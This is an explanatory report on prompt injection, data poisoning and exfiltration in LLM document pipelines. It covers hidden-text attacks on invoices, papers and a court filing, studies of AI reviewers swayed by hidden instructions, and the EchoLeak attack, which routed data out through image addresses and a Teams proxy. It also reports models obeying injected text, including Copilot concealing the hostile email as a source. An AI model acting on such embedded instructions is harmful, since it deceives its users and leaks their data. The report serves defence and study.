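# Security threats to LLM document-processing systems and layered defences against them

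## How an AI document pipeline works and where attacks enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations connect LLMs to their mailboxes, shared drives and business software so that staff can ask in plain language for a summary of a contract or a search through years of reports. The model is part of a document pipeline, the chain of software that takes in files, extracts their text, indexes and retrieves it, gives it to the model, and shows, stores or acts on the result.

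Outsiders write many of the documents that an AI pipeline processes, such as invoices from suppliers, CVs from job applicants and email from strangers. An attacker can therefore reach the model by sending a document, without breaking into anything. The attack may expose confidential information, make the answers incorrect (which security engineers call a loss of integrity), or give the attacker control of the machine that runs the software.

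### The route of one invoice

Suppose a furniture maker's timber supplier emails it an invoice as a PDF. An AI assistant reads invoices for the accounts department, prepares payments and answers questions about suppliers. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes an attack on a system like this. A hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and the company pays the wrong party. This is a scenario, not a reported theft, but businesses routinely receive invoices by email.

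The invoice arrives in a mailbox that accepts mail from anyone, where it crosses a trust boundary, the line between content or components a system may obey and those it must treat as possibly hostile. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides pipelines into eleven modules and puts the outer boundary at this point, because an attacker may have supplied the document and the document will stay in storage. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual lure for the human reader.

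Software then opens the PDF and extracts the text stored in the file, which can differ from what a person sees on the rendered page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with a harmless five-question algebra quiz. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the extracted text. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved it along with the rest, although both had detected something odd about the document. The test is too small to establish a failure rate, but it shows that a person checking the printed page can miss text that the model receives. Removing invisible text would not fully solve the problem. Microsoft (2025) points out in an account of its own defences that even a plain text file can carry an injected instruction, and people can overlook a visible one in the small print of a long invoice.

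Next the pipeline cuts the text into passages, or chunks. Microsoft's guide to designing such systems recommends that each chunk hold a single idea and that the software add fields such as a title, summary and keywords. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), chunks that are too large scatter the model's attention, while chunks that are too small break up the meaning. The timber invoice might yield one chunk with the goods and another with the payment terms and bank account. From here on, the pipeline can pass on a chunk without the rest of its document. Unless the pipeline attaches provenance, a record of where content came from and what has handled it, nothing about the chunk with the bank account shows that an outsider wrote it.

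To make the chunks searchable, an embedding model converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors and text together in an index, where the invoice may stay for months.

In March an accountant asks the assistant which bank account the timber supplier uses. The model's training did not cover the company's suppliers, so the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages from the document store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The system turns the question into a vector, finds the chunks whose vectors lie closest, and often runs a second model, a reranker, to rank them more precisely. These steps measure relevance and don't check accuracy, so the system can retrieve a false statement about the supplier's account as easily as a true one.

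A coordinating program then puts the best chunks and the question into a prompt, the text that the model will receive. Nouyep and colleagues place another trust boundary here, since anything an attacker has got into the store can now influence the answer directly. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also regard this step as a critical and little-studied weak point, because a prompt has limited room and the order of passages, and what the program cuts off, decide which evidence the model gets. A planted passage can therefore do harm just by pushing out a genuine one.

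The model generates an answer, which the application displays to the accountant or acts on, for instance by filling in a payment order. Often the assistant also files a note in the supplier's record. The pipeline indexes this note and retrieves it the next time someone asks about the supplier. The note now looks like the company's own text. If the account number in it is false, nothing shows that the number came from outside, which is the one sign that might have led somebody to check it.

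### Instructions and documents in one sequence

Before the model processes the prompt, software converts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The developer's standing instructions, the accountant's question and the supplier's invoice become a single sequence. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks misleads people because current LLMs do not separate instructions from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes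 the entry. Within an LLM, however, there is "only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood of the trick and limit what it achieves.

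Chat software separates messages with special tokens and labels each one as coming from the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool that has fetched something. Outsiders cannot write the genuine markers into a document, so a model that always looked back to the last genuine marker would identify the source correctly every time. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network could do this. But training does not force a model to learn that method. In ordinary conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of data come from tools, so style predicts the source almost perfectly. A model that relies on style therefore makes few mistakes, but it can mistake a document written in a user's style for a message from the user.

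Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on identical web text under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. Under the correct labels, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was still 85 per cent after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user input. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70 per cent where they measured the most.

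Newer models still have this fault. Edelman and colleagues compared how often six commercial models carried out a malicious task when it appeared in a tool's output and when the user asked for it directly. Attacks through the tool succeeded at 63 per cent of the direct rate with Claude Opus 4.8, 96 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 104 per cent with Claude Opus 5, for which the source made almost no difference. The test favoured the attacker because, unlike some real products, it did not filter the tool's output before the model read it.

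Many document pipelines give the model even less information about where text came from. In the typical case that Microsoft describes, the software joins the outside text to the user's prompt, so the invoice and the question may share one message and one label. Developers can wrap the invoice in delimiters and add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary. The application's own code does have the information that the invoice came from the mailbox, so a boundary that must hold every time has to be in that code, around the model.

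### Four threats and where they enter

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that it follows whoever wrote them instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The group demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. The possible harms they listed included data theft, fraud, falsified summaries and injections that spread by email. In the invoice example, the injection enters at receipt, stays inactive in the index and takes effect at generation. The possible damage depends on what the system allows the model to do. An assistant that only answers questions will give a wrong answer, one that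 can send email may leak data or send phishing links to colleagues, and one that can run commands may give the attacker control of the machine.

Exfiltration is the movement of private content out of a system to someone not entitled to it. In a document pipeline, it happens mostly at the display or action stage, when the model's output makes the application contact the outside world. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a leak of company data through an assistant's answer. Injections commonly trigger such leaks, but data can also be extracted without one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a person with ordinary access asks many innocent-looking questions and reconstructs protected documents from the replies.

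With data poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile material in the data a model is trained on or retrieves from. Poisoned training data affects the model before the invoice exists. A poisoned document in the retrieval index need not contain any instruction. A fluent letter stating that the timber supplier has changed banks is enough, if the index accepts it and retrieval ranks it highly. Such a letter is hard to filter because it contains no commands or oddities for a detector to find. Research on defences has lagged. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by tampering with the stored knowledge before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect that stage.

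A supply-chain compromise arrives through software, models or services that the pipeline's owner obtained from others, such as the library that opens PDFs, the embedding model or the package that passes requests to the LLM. The LiteLLM package compromise of March 2026 is an example. The hostile code runs with whatever rights the pipeline has, so the attacker doesn't need a malicious document or a way to manipulate the language model. A legitimate library can also contain a flaw that a specially made file exploits, in which case the attacker only needs to send the file.

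| Point on the invoice's route | What can go wrong there | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invoice arrives | Hostile code in an outside component; poisoned training data | Control of the machine and the data on it; correctness |
| Receipt | Injected instructions or false statements come in with the file | Nothing yet |
| Text extraction | A crafted file exploits a flaw in the reading software | Control of the machine |
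| Splitting and indexing | Poisoned passages settle in the store | Correctness of later answers |
| Retrieval and assembly | A planted passage outranks or displaces a genuine one | Correctness |
| Generation | The model follows an injected instruction | Correctness, plus whatever the model's tools can reach |
| Display or action | Private content leaves; a payment goes to the wrong account | Confidentiality; correctness of payments |
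| Reuse | False output returns as company knowledge | Correctness |

### What a theft of data needs

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a system is open to data theft by this means when it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that could carry the data away. The accounts assistant has all three if it can search the company's files, reads invoices from outside, and can send mail.

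The theft fails if any one of these three conditions is missing. An assistant that can open only the current invoice has no secrets to leak. If it reads only what trusted colleagues have written, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If the application blocks every way of sending data out, the model may still collect the company's price lists into an answer, but the answer stays on the accountant's screen. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

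Willison's test concerns data theft, so a pipeline can pass it and still lead to a payment to the wrong supplier. Showing the accountant an altered bank account requires no private data and no outbound communication, so removing either from the pipeline would not stop the attack. Refusing untrusted content would keep out the forged invoice, but the system could then no longer read invoices, and a model with poisoned training data could still answer wrongly.

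### Layers of control

Defence in depth means using several different controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Microsoft divides these controls into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic controls work most of the time. They include safety training and injection classifiers, which are separate models that label text as likely or unlikely to contain injected instructions. Willison scorns products that advertise a 95 per cent detection rate, because an attacker can rephrase and try again. Ordinary code enforces deterministic controls, such as a rule that blocks all outside images, whatever the model outputs. These controls guarantee protection only against the particular event they block, and Microsoft concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically.

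In separate guidance, Microsoft tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine both types. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving a component only the data and powers its task needs. For the timber invoice, a classifier might scan the text on arrival, and the assistant might have permission to draft payments but not to release them. The payment software could then compare the account number with the approved supplier record and hold any payment that does not match. This check works even if the invoice has completely misled the model, as long as the assistant cannot edit the supplier record. It does not protect an accountant who asks for the number in the chat window and types it into the bank's website.

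## Hidden instructions in research papers and a court filing

Conferences and journals ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers upload the paper to a chatbot and ask for an opinion, so the paper's author supplies text directly to the model that will evaluate it. On 1 July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers, invisible to human readers, in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

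*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports a similar search, run a week later, that found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Their authors had used white lettering or microscopic type. The hidden text called for a positive review in ten papers, a recommendation to accept in three, and both in two. In the remaining three, it outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and a few minor, easily repaired weaknesses. An editor would have more trouble spotting a review written from such an outline, since it would contain some criticism and look normal. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but the search covered only particular wordings and would have missed requests phrased differently.

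One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers", arguing that it could only affect someone who was breaking a ban on AI reviewing. Lin answers that a real trap would expose the AI without helping the author, for instance by making the model review some other paper. The hidden instructions in all 18 papers were written to benefit the papers' authors. An author can also hide such an instruction to get a good review and call it a test only if caught.

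The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It compared the hidden request to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even if the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. The statement permitted hidden text that only detects AI use. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), ICLR, another leading conference in the field, now formally classes hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

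### Experiments with AI reviewers

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a hidden instruction could change a review. The researchers made four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and three with a deliberate flaw in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini each reviewed every version 30 times with a hidden line that praised the paper and recommended acceptance, and 30 times without it.

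The study's preprint, *Invisible Text Injection*, reports that under a neutral request, the three models never recommended accepting the clean files but recommended accepting the altered ones 99.2 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Gemini's average score rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 5. The models identified every flaw in 18.9 per cent of reviews without the hidden line but only 8.5 per cent with it, so a reviewer who ignored the model's verdict and used only its list of problems would still have been misled.

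Asking for a stricter review did not solve this. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended minor revision for every manuscript and gave higher scores than before. In a further condition, reported in the preprint, the user told the models to reject the paper. The hidden line then had no significant effect on scores, but it still impaired the detection of flaws. Lin likewise found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Telling a model to reject or criticise a paper is of little help, however, to a reviewer who wants its honest opinion.

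Choi and colleagues used a single paper and three small, inexpensive models. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, used 180 real manuscripts in cardiology and critical care, half of them already published. Four models first recommended accepting or rejecting each manuscript. The researchers then hid in each Word file an instruction to reach the opposite verdict, and asked again. In a third round, they kept the hidden text but asked the models to disregard and report any recommendation in the manuscript. The verdict differed from the original in 608 of 720 cases (84.4 per cent) in the second round and 553 (76.8 per cent) in the third.

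| Model | Verdict changed, no warning | Verdict changed, with warning | Model noticed the hidden text, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Detecting the hidden text did not always stop a model from changing its verdict. DeepSeek reported the text in well over half of the manuscripts but changed its verdict on all but one. Claude detected it almost every time but still changed more than a third of its verdicts.

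Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning the models does not meaningfully reduce the problem, but their detailed figures suggest that it helps against a cheating author. The models had initially accepted 643 of the 720 submissions, so most of the hidden instructions were to reject the paper, which no author would want. In the 77 cases where the instruction was to accept, it succeeded 58 times without the warning (75 per cent) and 31 times with it (40 per cent). The sample is small, and Claude accounts for much of the improvement. The study also did not rerun the models on the unaltered manuscripts, so some changes of verdict may be ordinary variation between answers.

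Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran a larger experiment of 5,600 trials, using papers that two machine-learning conferences had published before November 2022, when high-capability chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

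Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, but newer ones are still vulnerable. *SafeReview* (2026) reports that machine-written hidden instructions also worked against commercial models including GPT-5.4. ICML itself provided more evidence on recent models when it hid instructions in every paper it received in 2026.

### How ICML and NeurIPS used hidden text

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. Policy A banned it, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use LLMs to help them understand a paper and polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable.

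To check compliance, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for any LLM to include both phrases in its review. Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah had described the approach in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, and Nihar Shah was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models the organisers tried complied more than 80 per cent of the time. This shows that early-2026 models still acted on text that users could not see, though they may not have changed a verdict as readily, because adding two harmless phrases gives a model less reason to refuse.

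The organisers found that 506 reviewers under Policy A had used an LLM in a total of 795 reviews, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because each paper's designated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's work in return, had broken the rule.

With penalties this heavy, the chance of a false match matters. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2). The organisers drew each paper's pair at random, so if a reviewer who did not use AI or know the pair happened to use two dictionary phrases, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 14 billion. The 795 flagged reviews made up about 1 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 80,000 reviews. If every one of them contained two dictionary phrases by accident, the chance of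 any false match at the conference would be about 1 in 180,000 (80,000 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁰)).

Real reviews may contain more than two of the phrases. Twenty phrases make 190 pairs, so if each of the 80,000 reviews contained twenty, the chance of a false match somewhere would rise to about 1 in 950, which is still small. This figure overstates the risk to honest reviewers because ICML acted only on reviews under Policy A. The calculation does not cover reviewers who found the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint, so a person checked every flagged review for such quotations.

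A match proves only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. They also concede that the method is easy to evade, particularly since it was publicly known for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the answer, and some models ignored the instruction. The count of 795 reviews is therefore a minimum, and most of them probably came from reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the result.

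ICML kept its ban on authors hiding instructions in their papers and announced that it would screen submissions for them. In February, ICML (2026) added that it would not penalise authors whose hidden text was meant only to detect AI reviewing. This rule makes the same distinction as Lin, between a trap and a request for favourable treatment. To apply it, ICML has to read the hidden text, because its presence alone no longer proves an attempt to cheat.

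NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran into this problem when it adopted the method for its December 2026 meeting. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word, which made some of the instructions visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the first paper, but reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second. Auer suspects other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it. The organising committee told the magazine that it was replying to reviewers who noticed the text and asking them not to penalise the papers.

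Auer also objects to the principle, arguing that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review, calls it a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah replies that researchers showed "overwhelming support" at ICML because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews.

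NeurIPS has declined to describe its method in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether ICML's calculation applies to NeurIPS's method. That calculation depends on drawing new phrases at random for every paper. If a conference used the same few common academic phrases for every paper, honest reviewers would sometimes use them by chance.

### Elliott v New York Bariatric Group

In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut penalised a litigant for hiding instructions to AI in a court filing. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, gives the dates. The litigant, Matthew Elliott, a non-lawyer representing himself, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. After the court refused to declare the company in default, Elliott filed a new motion on 24 July asking it to do so.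 The motion contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reading it to agree with the filing and work towards overturning the refusal. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reviewing the case on paper. On 31 July the court warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing for 4 August. Elliott kept hiding messages in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip, but none contained further instructions to an AI.

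At the hearing, Elliott claimed to have acted as a "dutiful citizen" auditing the court's AI systems, and described the later messages as a joke. In an email to Koebler (2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*), Elliott argued that the text would never come to light if the court used no AI, and that the audit would have served its purpose if an AI encountered it. But an AI that encountered the text might have obeyed it and given its reader a slanted summary. Elliott could have audited the court with a harmless signal like ICML's two phrases instead of asking for a ruling.

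The court does not use AI to process documents, so the hidden text could not have influenced it. Spader still held that the attempt was an abuse, because the integrity of a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the concealed message to an automated agent communicating secretly with a juror during a trial. The text could also have reached an AI tool used by the defendant's lawyers, who received the filings. Harris Beach Murtha points out that opposing lawyers now routinely put incoming documents through AI.

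On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but the lawsuit continues. Alston Privacy attributes the narrow sanction partly to Elliott's lack of a lawyer. Requiring paper also removes the means of attack, because a printed sheet has no stored text for software to extract.

Spader found no American precedent and drew on a Brazilian labour court case in which lawyers were fined for hiding instructions in a filing, as Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts. Alston Privacy adds that the Brazilian court's own AI tool detected the text. A person reading on paper detected the other attempt, partly by luck, because the hidden text left a noticeable white space. Text that takes up no visible room would leave no such gap.

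### Why stored text can differ from the page

A PDF stores a page as a set of drawing instructions, which for text specify the characters, font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows these instructions to display the page. Extraction software mainly collects the characters, so that people can search the document or copy a passage, and may ignore their colour and size. Letters that match the background, are too small to see or lie beyond the edge of the page can therefore be extracted as ordinary text. A PDF can also record the shape a font draws for a character separately from the letter that the character stands for, so the page can show one word while the software extracts another.

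Much invisible text has a legitimate purpose. A searchable scan is usually a picture of a page with invisible text behind it, and screen readers for blind people rely on stored text that nobody sees. A pipeline that rejected every file with hidden text would exclude a large part of many company archives.

Text extraction often discards colours, positions and fonts. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, call this flattening and argue that it destroys the evidence a security check needs. The sentence "approve this application" might be unremarkable in a visible paragraph of a covering letter but suspicious in white type at the foot of a page, and after flattening the two are identical. They therefore recommend inspecting the file before extracting the text.

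### Finding hidden text in PDFs

One check is to render each page as an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR), and look for words that appear only in the text extracted from the file. This would probably have exposed the hidden text in Elliott's motion. But the pipeline must render and read every page, and both OCR mistakes and the legitimate invisible text in scans cause false alarms. Programs also display some PDFs differently, so the rendered image may not exactly match the page the user sees.

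The pipeline can instead discard the stored text and give the model only what OCR reads from the image. OCR works from the pixels of the rendered page, so it cannot detect white text on a white background, and Harris Beach Murtha's alert is wrong to state that it would. OCR may still read faint or very small type that a person overlooks. Replacing the stored text also introduces recognition errors, which could be serious in a column of figures, and loses any useful descriptions stored behind the images. Thienpreecha and Subramanian add that attackers can target the OCR step itself.

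A third option is to train a detector on both the structure and the text of the file. To test this, Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, including business memos, forms, invoices and course handouts. A third of them contained hidden instructions. Many of these had a harmless counterpart made from the same original document, which made it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising how the researchers had produced the files.

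Their best detector combined evidence from the file's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 documents not seen in training, it found 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Prompt Guard, an injection classifier from Meta that reads only extracted text, found about a quarter of the infected files. Detectors that used only structure also did poorly, so neither the wording nor the hiding place was enough evidence by itself.

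A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent is a bigger problem in an ordinary archive, where hidden instructions are presumably rare. If 100 files in 100,000 contained them, a detector with the same error rates would catch nearly all 100 but would also flag about 4,000 harmless files. Somebody would have to inspect every flagged file, and only about one in 40 would contain hidden instructions.

The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods that were absent from its training data. One family of attacks hid its message in an acrostic, where the first letters of words or lines spell something out. Given an infected file and its harmless counterpart, the detector rated the infected one as more suspicious only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance. All the documents were synthetic and no attacker was adapting to the detector, so results on real files could be worse.

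A perfect test score can mislead anyone comparing detection products. A simple model based on word frequencies achieved one, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied partly on marker words from their own generator, which an attacker's file would not contain.

### Cleaning web pages and characters

A pipeline can also clean a document without checking it for an attack. Sanitising removes elements that the reader would not see, such as hidden text in a web page's code. Normalising converts characters to a standard form and removes invisible ones, which can disguise a word or hide a message between ordinary letters.

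In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested both on 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, using RAG systems with several open models. The models were already instructed to ignore any commands in the retrieved text. Some runs added a third measure, which required every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage and regenerated any that did not. The table shows how often the models followed an injected instruction.

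| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Sanitised | Normalised | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

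Each cleaning step worked against the hiding methods it was designed for and had almost no effect on others. Sanitising did not remove the invisible characters, and normalising had no noticeable effect on hidden passages. Neither step did much against instructions in accessibility labels, so the improvement there probably came from the citation rule.

The measured drawbacks were small. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and more than 150 milliseconds to the slowest responses. Normalising added 5 milliseconds. With both steps in place, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. However, stripping all invisible characters can damage legitimate text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which use them to control how letters join. Some common forms of normalisation also turn a superscript 2 into an ordinary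 2, which changes the meaning of a formula.

In tests on 2,350 real web pages, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time with all three measures in place. When Guo and Wei used instructions adapted to get past defences, the rate rose to 5.4 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent without any of the measures. The order of the defences stayed the same, but even 4 or 5 per cent is a high failure rate for a system that answers thousands of questions a day.

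About half of the attacks that still succeeded used commands in the visible text of the page, which cleaning would not remove. In another fifth, the user's question happened to resemble the injected task, so following the instruction looked much like answering the question. Most of the rest used disguised characters inside code samples, where normalisation can miss them.

Howard's quiz test produced a related failure with recent assistants. Besides the sixth algebra problem, the altered PDF contained several other hidden items, including a request that the assistant identify itself, one involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. In the answer sheets, neither Claude nor Codex complied with any of these, and Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as document content and not as instructions. But both solved the sixth problem, which read like part of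 the quiz.

A filter that looks for commands would miss the sixth problem, because a quadratic equation contains nothing hostile. Comparing the file with the rendered page would have found six problems in the file and five on the page, without judging the wording. The pipeline could then have withheld the sixth before either assistant read it.

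## EchoLeak, a leak of company data through an assistant's answer

When a model can search a company's private files, an outsider's instruction can make it reveal their contents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email, documents and chats. The team named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, presents it as the first zero-click flaw found in a major AI application. A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product.

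EchoLeak is number CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, add that partial fixes came in April. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knows of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before the patch.

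### One email and an ordinary question

Anyone who could email an employee could attempt the attack. The attacker didn't need a company account and never used Copilot, which only staff could open.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, cloud storage and Office files, as well as the company's internal sites and Teams chats. The attack could leak anything in the model's context (its current input), including earlier parts of the conversation and any names that Copilot had loaded in advance. It could not leak files that Copilot had not fetched, so the damage depended partly on what the employee asked about.

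The attack could begin without the employee opening the email, once they asked Copilot a question and its search selected the email as relevant. Aim Labs did not know how the search ranked passages, so it wrote a long email covering many everyday office subjects. In the demonstration, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics. The email's instructions then entered the context alongside the company's own files. They told the model to put the most sensitive information from that context into the web address of an image.

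### How displaying an answer sends data out

The model writes its answer as text with simple formatting marks, which the chat window turns into headings, links and pictures. For a picture, the answer contains only an address, and the browser requests the file from the server at that address.

The request includes the whole address, and servers routinely log it. An address can also contain extra text after the server's name, which is how websites receive search terms. If a model writes a confidential sales figure in that text, the browser sends the figure to whoever runs the server, even if no picture comes back. The employee sees at most a broken image. A link can contain data in the same way, but the browser sends it only if somebody clicks the link.

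An assistant that cannot send email may therefore still have an outbound channel, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. A developer who checks only the model's tools would miss it, because the chat window makes the request.

### The controls that failed

Microsoft had several controls against attacks of this kind. The first was a set of injection classifiers meant to stop the email before the model read it. Aim Labs evaded them by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Business email is full of requests to find, compile and send things, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would also block much legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers.

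If an instruction did reach the model, Copilot was supposed to remove outside links and images from the answer before displaying it, so that the browser would have no address to contact. But the filter recognised only the usual notation for links and images. It missed an equivalent one that the chat window also accepted, so the attacker's image stayed in the answer.

The browser also enforced the Copilot page's content security policy, which listed the sites from which it could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, including a Teams service that would fetch material from any outside address on request. The browser contacted only the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but it required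 the employee to accept an invitation. The Teams route removed that step, which made the attack zero-click.

Copilot also names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee to a stranger's email. The attacker had written in the email that the recipient should never mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it as a source.

### What the proposed fixes would cost

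Reddy and Gujral assess a range of fixes. They ran no experiments, so their judgements about which fix would stop which step are based only on reasoning.

Some of the fixes separate outside content from internal files. One is to label outside text and tell the model not to obey it, but this is only a probabilistic control. Another is to have the retrieval code sort sources by how far the company trusts them and use only one level of trust for each answer, drawing on internal files by default and on outside mail only when the user asks for it. This control is deterministic because code enforces it, but it would make the assistant less useful. An account manager who asks whether a client's latest email agrees with the signed contract needs both sources in one answer, and companies connect assistants to mailboxes in large part to answer such questions.

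Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table of fixes marks the same rule as failing against the final leak. The rule would have stopped the email that Aim Labs sent, which had no effect unless Copilot retrieved it. It would fail if a colleague had saved a stranger's document in an internal folder, because the retrieval code would treat the document as the company's own.

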